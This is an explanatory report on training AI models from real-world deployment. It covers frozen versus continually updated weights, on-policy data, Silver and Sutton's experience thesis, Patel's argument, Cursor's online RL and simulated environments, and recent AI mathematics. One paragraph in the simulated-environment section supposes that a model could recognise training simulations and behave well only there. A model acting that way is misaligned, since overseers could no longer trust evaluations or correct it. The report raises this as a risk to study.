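# Reinforcement learning from real-world deployment as the next way to train AI

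## What learning from deployment means

Learning from deployment means changing an AI model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, based on what happens while the model works for real users or acts in the physical world. Most AI models in use in 2026 do not learn this way. Their makers train, test and release them, and the weights then stay fixed until a new version comes out.

In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton predict that data from AI systems' own interactions with the world will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". Both work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. Their prediction is hard to assess because people use the phrase "learning from experience" for very different things. It can mean a chatbot that keeps notes on its user, or a network whose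 weights change every two hours.

### From human text to a released model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its weights in small steps so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens. This material is usually called "human text", but the term is now only roughly accurate, since OpenAI lists synthetic data from its own earlier models alongside web pages and source code.

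Pretraining produces a network that continues documents. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that such a network is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, typically on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. In the version that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward (a number that tells it how well it did) together with a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,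 as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training*:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $y_1$ to $y_T$ its tokens in order, and $\theta$ the weights. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

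Suppose a developer wants a model to write better programs. The model attempts the same problem ten times. Two attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and the other eight earn 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the passing attempts scored 0.8 above average and the failures 0.2 below. The update shifts the weights to make the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to those differences. The process then repeats with the changed model. The popular algorithm GRPO works this way, with some scaling and some protection against overly large steps. Someone has to write the tests, but not a correct solution. Where no program can check the answer, developers often ask people to rank alternative answers and derive the reward from the rankings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

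During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, and at some point they stop training. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, nearly all the test results come from the final snapshots. The company published the card on 1 September 2026, for a model whose knowledge ends in June of that year.

From then on, nothing that a user types alters those weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, its guide for software developers, Anthropic commits to never changing the weights behind a given model name and to giving any updated version a new name. The surrounding software can still change, including the systems that route requests and the classifiers that screen them for safety, so users may notice small differences in behaviour even though the weights are the same. Two model names can also share the same weights,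 as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do with different safeguards. A change in a product's behaviour since last month is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the development cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen before evaluation, outside testers examine the same model that the public later gets.

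### Weights and context

A frozen model can still use new information if it is in the model's context, which is the text and other input available to it while it works. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to working memory. Facts that the model can state without having them in its context come from its weights, and Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes that store of facts as a side effect of learning to predict text.

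If a programmer tells a coding assistant that the team indents with tabs, the assistant complies for the rest of the session because the instruction is in its context. In the next session the instruction is gone, unless software saved it in a note and added the note to the new context. If the correction were trained into the model's weights, the note would be unnecessary, but the change might also affect users who indent with spaces, and it would be harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a document that a model retrieves, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights.

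### On-policy and off-policy data

Reinforcement learning has an awkward requirement that matters a good deal once the data come from real users. The standard rule for the update, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The left side is the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward $J$ rises fastest. The right side gives a way to estimate it by collecting rollouts, finding the change in weights that would make each one more probable, multiplying that change by the rollout's reward $r$, and averaging the results. The subscript means that the rollouts have to come from $\pi_\theta$, the current model. Each update changes the model slightly, so the old rollouts can no longer be used in this estimate.

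Data from the current version of the model are on-policy, and everything else is off-policy, including people's writing, another model's answers and the model's own attempts from before its last update. The label therefore depends on when developers use the data. In the definition that *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, a rollout is on-policy in the training round that produced it and off-policy in every later round. (A neighbouring pair of terms, online and offline, usually concerns something else, namely whether fresh interaction continues during training or the dataset is fixed from the start.)

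Zhao and colleagues note that off-policy data can still help by exposing a model to behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably on its own, while on-policy training improves it in the situations it actually gets into. Purely on-policy training is rare, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), partly because the computers that generate rollouts run in parallel with the ones that train the model. But stale data can do considerable harm. In that paper's experiment with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems dropped substantially under the plain policy gradient as the data grew more off-policy, and PPO, a more cautious algorithm, stopped improving. The experiment covers one small model and one benchmark, but the formula also gives reason to expect such problems.

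Users' interactions with a model deployed in January are on-policy only for that model. A company that wants on-policy data from real use therefore has to keep deploying new checkpoints.

### Continual learning, the wider term

Continual learning is an older name for learning that continues without starting over. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the classical setting, in which a model is trained on a sequence of tasks and must do well on each new one without losing the earlier ones, although most of the earlier data are no longer available. The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, where updates for the new task damage what the network knew before.

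Researchers now use the term much more loosely. Hou and colleagues identify three assumptions in the classical work: that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that what a system learns ends up in its weights, and that updates use data someone else supplied or collected earlier. They replace these assumptions with open questions about when, where and how learning occurs. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning about as broadly as possible, as increasing competence while the world changes. Its formal "update" may alter the weights, edit a prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing at all. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, an overview for practitioners, counts only changes to the weights, but allows them in periodic batches as well as one example at a time.

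Continual learning includes continuing to pretrain a model on this month's news and, by looser definitions, giving a model with frozen weights a place to store notes, but neither is deployment learning.

### Four questions

Four questions distinguish deployment learning from related methods: who generated the data, whether the setting was real or simulated, what changed as a result, and how soon the change reached users.

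Learning from deployment requires experience, which Silver and Sutton define as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They contrast experience with human data, such as books, expert demonstrations and ratings, but add in a footnote that the two are not exact opposites, since people are part of an agent's environment. Their example is a dog, which learns entirely from experience, much of it involving its owner. User feedback is therefore both human data and experience, because a person produces it in reaction to something the model did.

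Silver and Sutton care more about whether a reward comes from judging an action beforehand or from measuring its consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the cake, while someone who bakes it and says it tasted good is reporting a consequence. Silver and Sutton call a reward computed from such reports a grounded reward. By that standard, much ordinary chatbot feedback doesn't clearly qualify as grounded. A thumbs-up given two seconds after the answer appears is closer to the expert's approval than to the baker's report, even though it comes from a real user doing real work.

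A setting is real if the model's actions affect people or things outside the training set-up. In a simulation, developers can reset everything and let the model try again thousands of times, but they can't do that after the model deletes a customer's files.

In this report, a model learns from deployment only if its weights change. Silver and Sutton's definition is broader. They let an agent adapt "by any means", which includes adapting in context as well as changing a network's weights. Someone could accept their whole forecast and still expect future models to have fixed weights, with all the learning kept in notes and records outside the model. People disagree about whether that would be enough, and counting notes as deployment learning would settle the question by definition.

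Frozen and continual training differ in how long a model waits to learn from feedback, and no particular number of days separates them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the two with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the frozen arrangement, its developers gather feedback for months, then train, test and release a second version. In the continual arrangement, the weights change as users accept, reject or correct suggestions. The delay determines how often the model can act on what it has learned and see whether that worked. A model updated every two hours could get a dozen such corrections a day, compared with one a year for a model updated yearly.

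### Five hard cases

A chatbot that remembers its user's name does not count as learning from deployment, because the model's weights don't change. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT keeps such details as saved memories. The newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* condenses many past conversations in the background and gives the model the result as context. However, OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that the company may also train later models on chats and saved memories if the user's settings allow it. The same remark can therefore be used both as context in the next conversation and as training data for a future model.

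A model that a company trains once a year on old chat logs follows that second route and is a borderline case of learning from deployment. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists "no" for training on users' interactions with that model and "yes" for user data from the company's other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The data came from real use and training did change weights, but GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, so the answers in those logs all came from other networks and are off-policy. In this case the product line learns slowly from deployment, although no individual network does.

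A theorem prover that practises against a proof checker learns from experience without being deployed. According to Silver and Sutton, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more. It generated them in practice sessions that its developers could restart at will. This example is less clear-cut than a flight simulator, because a proof checker doesn't simulate anything, and the proofs it accepts during practice are real proofs.

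The software company Cursor updates its code-completion model several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the model trains on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. This training counts as learning from deployment on all four questions. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step, and it moves this quickly to keep the data on-policy.

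Whether a robot that improves from its own failures is learning from deployment depends on where its training data comes from. A warehouse robot learns from deployment, without any human rating, if it drops a box, its operators log the camera images and motor commands, and a training run that night makes the same grip less likely. Engineers might instead rebuild the dropped box in a simulator and let the model practise there ten thousand times before they send new weights back to the warehouse. That case is borderline because the simulator supplied nearly all of the data, although the problem came from the warehouse.

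## The argument that experience must replace human data

Silver and Sutton wrote their essay as a chapter for an MIT Press book, and it contains no new experiments. They argue from the history of their field and from what they think human text leaves out.

They begin by arguing that developers have already used most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures for either claim. They add that a model cannot learn a theorem nobody has proved by copying, because no archive contains it. They think synthetic data helps only for a while, because a model eventually outgrows any fixed method of producing it. An agent's own interactions don't have that problem. For example, a program that learns chess by playing itself gets a stronger opponent every time it improves.

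### What Silver and Sutton expect to change

Most chatbots work in short episodes, with little carried over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to have one continuous stream of actions and observations lasting months or years, so it can pursue goals whose results take a long time to appear. They imagine a health assistant that reads data from a user's wearable devices over many months and changes its advice as the user's sleep data change. Some of its steps might do no good at first, or even a little harm, but help the user later.

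The agent would also do more than exchange text. Silver and Sutton call text a "human-privileged" channel because animals have nothing like it and communicate with the same body they use for everything else. Future agents would run code, operate computers, point telescopes and move robot arms in laboratories, then observe the results. Their rewards would come from those results, because a human who rates actions in advance can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize.

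The essay is most speculative about reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect agents to find better ones. They also worry that agents trained to reason like people will inherit human mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each view by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton would therefore give an agent a world model, which learns to predict the effects of the agent's actions, and have the agent correct the model whenever a prediction fails.

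The historical point is fair, but it shows only that somebody has to run the experiments. Chemists could keep running them and publishing the results, and each new model could learn from the journals. Silver and Sutton also need to show that this route is too slow or loses too much of what the chemists learn. That is plausible for practical skills, which people rarely write down in full, but Silver and Sutton don't argue for it in any detail.

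Silver and Sutton thought the change was imminent. Systems trained with reinforcement learning had beaten the best human players at Go, poker and StarCraft, but the method had succeeded only in simulators with a clear score, not on messier problems. Language models then handled a broader range of tasks, and researchers dropped much of the older toolbox, including methods for exploring unfamiliar options and for estimating rewards far in the future. By early 2025, prototype agents could operate an ordinary computer, and reinforcement learning had begun to work on open-ended reasoning. So they concluded that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" was already powerful enough for this change.

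Sutton has since sounded less satisfied with today's technology. When he and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. His earlier confidence in the technology depended heavily on the condition that it be used with "appropriately chosen algorithms".

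### Patel's complaint about wasted data

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar prediction for a different reason. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) argues that AI companies discard their most valuable data. Patel says they are betting that a model which practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of artificial environments will become a general problem solver. He compares this model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

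Deployment reveals things that artificial training tasks don't, such as what goes on inside the organisations that use the model and which mistakes it tends to make there. Patel estimates that labs already use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model. Deployment may be the only source of experience for some skills, such as building a company or winning an election. Each attempt takes months or years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Patel allows that practice on artificial tasks might generalise to such cases, and calls this an open empirical question.

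"Discard" is somewhat too strong, since OpenAI does train new models on some user data. But Patel has in mind a model that works with someone for a week and keeps what it learned, which is very different from adding old logs to the next model's training data.

The two arguments also require different kinds of experience. An agent that runs its own chemistry experiments in a sealed laboratory would satisfy Silver and Sutton, but Patel's argument depends on contact with customers.

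### The case in seven premises

Neither Silver and Sutton nor Patel sets the case out in steps. The following list is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for deployment learning to become the main way that AI improves:

1. Human records no longer suffice to make models much better.
2. Practice in simulated environments cannot supply what the records lack.
3. Live use carries enough information to make up the difference.
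4. Live use also yields a usable signal of success, so that training can tell good attempts from bad ones.
5. Developers can write that signal into the weights without ruining the model's older skills.
6. Notes and long context, which leave the weights alone, are no substitute.
7. The risks of a model that keeps changing after release are manageable.

Silver and Sutton define experience so broadly that they could give up the claims about simulation and notes and keep most of their forecast, but Patel relies heavily on both claims.

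Most of the premises are also matters of degree. For example, if simulated practice could teach a coding model nearly everything except the habits of particular companies, live use would still be useful as a finishing step, but the prediction that it will become the main source of improvement would be wrong.

### Do human records still suffice?

The first premise is true if it means that imitating human text is not enough on its own. Few developers of leading models would dispute this, since they all add reinforcement learning. The more interesting version is that a model that *starts* from human text will be limited to roughly human ability.

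The best evidence for such a ceiling comes from Go. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Huang and Lin report in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that this change raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much, so a lead of 1,300 is enormous. Some of the gain came from AlphaGo Zero's redesigned network. Go is also unusually well suited to this approach, because its rules are exact and a computer can play any number of games at no cost except electricity.

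Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, and the only human data they mention for it are the hundred thousand or so proofs it started from. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger human contribution. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It was then trained on some 300,000 single steps from human-written proofs, each paired with the state of the proof at that point. The practice problems also had a human origin. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Translation errors didn't matter much, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

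AlphaProof then learned from experience by proposing steps to Lean, a program that checks every line of a formal proof, and training on the results. This took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a search of 300 simulated steps per problem. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more search, so practice clearly taught the system something that the human proofs had not. With a companion system for geometry, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, the first medal-level performance by an AI.

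One part of AlphaProof comes close to deployment learning because it changes the system's weights in response to the problem at hand. When ordinary search failed to solve a problem, the system generated many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues found that this solved a further 15 per cent of the problems in two sets of competition mathematics, beyond those solved with 12 chip-hours of search per problem. It took up to hundreds of chip-days for each problem. However, the system was still training on exercises that it had generated itself and could retry any number of times, with Lean checking every attempt.

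DeepSeek-R1, the essay's other example, has a similar history. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, present it as a model that learned to reason through reward. Silver and Sutton cite it as a success for "replacing expert generated data with self-generated data". But *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study of how the model performs on medical licensing questions, traces it to a base model that was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its developers also gave it a curated set of worked examples alongside the reinforcement learning. "Replacing" is the wrong word because DeepSeek added experience to a model already trained on a very large amount of human text.

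### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Silver and Sutton wrote that in mathematics, as in coding and science, the knowledge that models can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". In the autumn of 2026, language models went well beyond what anyone had written down.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just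 solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic problem related to P versus NP. Scott Aaronson discussed these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

These models began with human text, but no human text contained the proofs. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed human ceiling, at least in mathematics. It also challenges claims that Silver and Sutton made earlier in the year. Sutton argued in June that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, so it is incapable of real discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said that trying to reach superintelligence through language models would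 fail. The proofs are stronger evidence against Sutton's claim than against Silver's, which could still be right because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not superintelligence.

Sutton could answer that Lean did the evaluating. That answer has some force for the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code, but less for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) found that only about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. A proof checker would have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of them the day after posting them, as reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026).

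None of this shows that human text was enough, because the leading companies also train their models by reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton count as experience. In their essay, they claim only that imitation "in isolation" will probably not reach superhuman ability on many important topics. The autumn's results are consistent with that claim, and it is hard to think of a success by a current language model that wouldn't be. Because this central claim is compatible with so many results, it is safer than their remarks about language models but also predicts less.

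The results give even less support to learning from live use. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model already had the ability to solve them before it was prompted, and live use had no obvious part in that. Mathematics is also the subject where experience is easiest to get, because a computer can check a proof, whereas testing a new drug requires patients and testing a business plan requires a market. A model could surpass every mathematician by practising in a data centre and still be unable to find out whether a drug works.

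Alpöge's proof is a slightly different case, because a human expert guided Claude's approach much of the way. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," a remark Mowshowitz quoted the following month. If Anthropic never trains on those exchanges, what Claude learned from Alpöge about how to tackle such a problem won't be in its weights. Patel complains about this kind of loss, though it evidently didn't prevent the proof.

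### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to build agents that learn from experience. The companies disagree about both human data and simulation.

Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to train AI without human data. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that runs out, and in NVIDIA's announcement of a joint engineering project he calls the discovery of new knowledge "the harder problem of AI". Huang and Lin, whose venture capital firm Sequoia co-led the company's first funding round, describe a "superlearner" that gets no pretraining and imitates nobody. It is supposed to discover everything from basic movement to new science by acting "in a world built to teach it". Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company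 raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. One backer is Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also offers start-ups access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for this plan, but AlphaProof isn't, because it was trained on 300 billion tokens of text and code. Silver and Sutton themselves described another difficulty, which is that the game-playing systems never moved from simulators to open-ended problems in the real world. Ineffable has to build worlds rich enough to make that move possible, and whoever builds them decides what they contain, which reintroduces some human knowledge. A system that invented a language in such a world would still have to learn English, presumably from people or their records.

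Sutton and Javed don't object to human data in the same way. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that companies can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the "big disagreement" is about what happens afterwards, when the model stops learning. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but both he and Javed reject the simulator.

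Javed and Sutton base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Part of the argument is almost a matter of logic. The world contains other agents, and if two of them are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on where the agent is, so it has to keep adjusting as it moves around. A simulator written by people is far simpler than the real world and leaves out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors, which is Sutton's example. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. People would have to work out how to do this before they could write good synthetic data for it, whereas the drone could learn by flying around.

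Oak Lab's design follows from this argument. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes an agent in which every part keeps learning and every weight has its own learning speed, which the agent also learns. To invent its own abstractions, the agent picks out a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so, learns to predict what will follow, and uses the prediction in its plans. Oak Lab's algorithms do not store or replay old data, according to BetaKit, and the company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes in the interview that this is impossible with current hardware, where the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts, but hopes to see it in five to ten years. Javed also says that developers could not simply switch on the new algorithms in an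 existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its first knowledge.

The hypothesis implies that no simulator contains everything, which is a weaker conclusion than Sutton and Javed want. A flight simulator leaves out nearly the whole world, and pilots still learn a lot in one. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, raised a version of this objection when she said that several newer self-driving car companies have trained their systems mostly in simulation, and that it seems to work. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it took to build the simulation, find where it differed from real roads, and repeatedly fix it. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience and correct it whenever its predictions turn out wrong. That is a good reply about cost, but with it he gives up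 the claim that simulation can't work. The choice for any particular job then depends on whether building a good enough simulation costs less than learning from the real thing.

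## Simulated environments compared with live use

Software is a good test of whether training in simulation is enough, because developers can copy a programmer's working environment almost perfectly. Cursor trains its code-completion model on live traffic, but it trained another model, Composer 2, inside a copy of its product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that copy in detail.

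### Training inside a copy of the product

Developers call a simulated workplace of this kind a reinforcement learning (RL) environment. It consists of a starting state, a task, tools and a way of scoring the result. Composer 2 edits whole software projects, so its starting state is a folder of source code on a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. The model receives a request and can read and change files, run commands, and search the code or the web. The score depends mainly on the state of the files when the model stops.

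Cursor tried to make Composer 2's simulated training sessions as close to real ones as possible. The model trains with the tools it will have in the product. Some of those tools rely on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a second copy of the servers for training. Each virtual machine can hold a complete programming environment, including a browser. A few differences are deliberate. Cursor filters all internet traffic so that an agent in training can't affect anything outside, and it makes some tools stricter than the real ones so that the model learns to use them precisely.

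Cursor scores each attempt on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, then compares the score with the average for the same problem, as GRPO does. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, but Cursor left that step out. If every attempt is equally correct and they differ only slightly in style, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large update.

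The score also includes a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the amount of text in the attempt with the number of tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With the simple values $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, which are only for illustration, the formula reduces to $x/(1+x)$. The first unit of effort then costs 0.5 and the tenth costs about 0.009. The penalty pushes the model to handle easy requests quickly, but hardly discourages it from continuing with a hard one.

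Cursor gives smaller rewards for coding style and clear communication, and it added more rewards when the model picked up odd habits, such as writing long trains of thought in code comments. All these rewards are based on the company's opinion of what programmers will like. By Silver and Sutton's standard, they are mostly judgements made in advance, although running a program to see whether it works measures a consequence.

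Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. On CursorBench, the company's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up, or 73.0 as reported by its maker. Practice in an exact copy of the workplace can't account for all of the improvement, because Cursor first trained the model on a large amount of additional code. Such practice evidently helps, but a strong general model can do as well without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Cursor had no part in training, scored 63.9 on CursorBench, slightly higher than Composer 2.

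### What a copy provides and leaves out

In a simulated environment, a model's mistakes do no harm and developers can reset everything. Cursor can save the full state of a virtual machine in the middle of an attempt, so a hardware fault doesn't destroy hours of work. Each of its computing clusters can start more than 500 virtual machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands of them.

The main benefit of a simulated environment is fair comparison. An agent can attempt the same problem repeatedly from the same starting point, so its attempts differ only in what it did and in some random variation. In live use, two users almost never bring the same problem, so a better result with one may just mean that the request was easier.

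Designers of a simulated environment have to decide what to include, and it is easy to get this wrong. Cursor compared public benchmarks with CursorBench, whose tasks come from its own engineers' working sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench. CursorBench instructions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. Public benchmarks also tend to accept only a narrow set of solutions, and they check whether code runs but not whether it is maintainable.

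The work people give to AI models also changes over time. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first, partly because engineers started handing over longer jobs, such as monitoring experiments and analysing data. A simulation that was accurate last year can therefore train a model for work people now do differently. Cursor keeps CursorBench up to date by collecting new tasks from its engineers. It trains Composer 2 in a simulation, but still has to watch real use to know what to simulate.

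The user is the hardest part of the workplace to copy. Developers can give another language model a goal and a personality and have it answer the agent's questions as a user would. This is cheap, and they can rerun the same conversation as often as they like. But the simulated user's goals come only from its developers or its training data. If it states its request completely at the start, as benchmark tasks tend to, the agent never learns to work out what an incomplete 390-character request means. Cursor separately tests how its model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, which suggests that the company does not expect ordinary coding tasks to cover them.

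A model might also learn to distinguish a simulated environment from live use. Training rewards good behaviour only in the simulation, so a model that recognised the simulation could behave well there and differently elsewhere without losing any reward. The clues could be small, such as an unusual network setting or a project that is too tidy. Cursor redirects its agents' internet traffic without using the settings that would normally reveal the redirection. It says it does this for realism, but the method also removes one such clue. More training in the same simulation would not expose the problem, because every score would still come from the simulation.

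### Replayable as well as checkable

Patel's case against relying on simulation begins with computer use, meaning work that an AI does by operating ordinary websites and applications. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he writes that progress has been much slower there than in coding and mathematics, even though the results are easy to check, since an order either went through or it didn't. He argues that a task has to be replayable as well as checkable. A thousand agents can each fix the same bug in their own copy of a project, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

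Developers can make a task replayable by building an accurate copy of the software it uses, such as Gmail or Slack, for agents to practise on, but Patel says this currently takes too much labour. He expects computer use to improve greatly once AI can write these copies itself, which would also be good coding practice. He mentions other possible causes of the slow progress in computer use, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining and the space video takes up in a model's context. Any of these could explain some of the lag, so computer use is only suggestive evidence for his rule.

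Replaying a task also has to be quick and inexpensive. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) identifies the time and expense of interaction as the main obstacle to extending the recent successes of reinforcement learning. A robot can move only as fast as its hardware allows. In machine-learning engineering, a single action may mean training a model for days, and in science it can take months to validate a discovery. A developer could repeat any of these, but could not afford thousands of attempts.

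One of Cursor's test problems shows how much a developer gains from replaying a task. A programmer complains that a job succeeded on its second and third tries but still ended with an error message about three failed attempts. The agent gets the complaint, the relevant code and the logs of the live service, which also contain some unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool, which translated the program so that an old error survived into later tries. Suppose a developer turns this into a practice task and starts a hundred agents from identical copies. Sixty chase the warnings, thirty hide the error message and ten find the fault in the build tool. The developer can pick out the ten with a test that makes the first try fail and the second succeed, and that also checks that genuine failures still produce an error. The next update then makes the steps those ten took more probable.

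Suppose an agent runs an online shop for bicycle parts. It chooses a supplier, sets prices and buys advertising, and after eight months the shop closes. Perhaps the prices were too high, the supplier was slow, a competitor held a sale, or it rained all spring. The closure is a single outcome for thousands of decisions. The agent can't return to the first day and try lower prices, and if it opens another shop, the season and the competitors will be different.

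Luck makes this worse. If a better strategy raised a shop's chance of survival from 10 to 15 per cent, a standard statistical test would need about 680 shops following each strategy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Cursor could start the same number of practice machines in about three seconds.

Real businesses get some information sooner than this. The shop has sales figures every day, and it can show different prices to different visitors and compare the results within weeks. The agent can also practise bookkeeping or writing product descriptions in a simulated copy of the shop. It is much harder to simulate how these decisions work together over months as customers and competitors respond.

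### How far practice carries over

A model might still learn to run a shop without practising on one, if practice on other tasks made it good enough at solving problems in general. One measure of such progress is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

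Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated those results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

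The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

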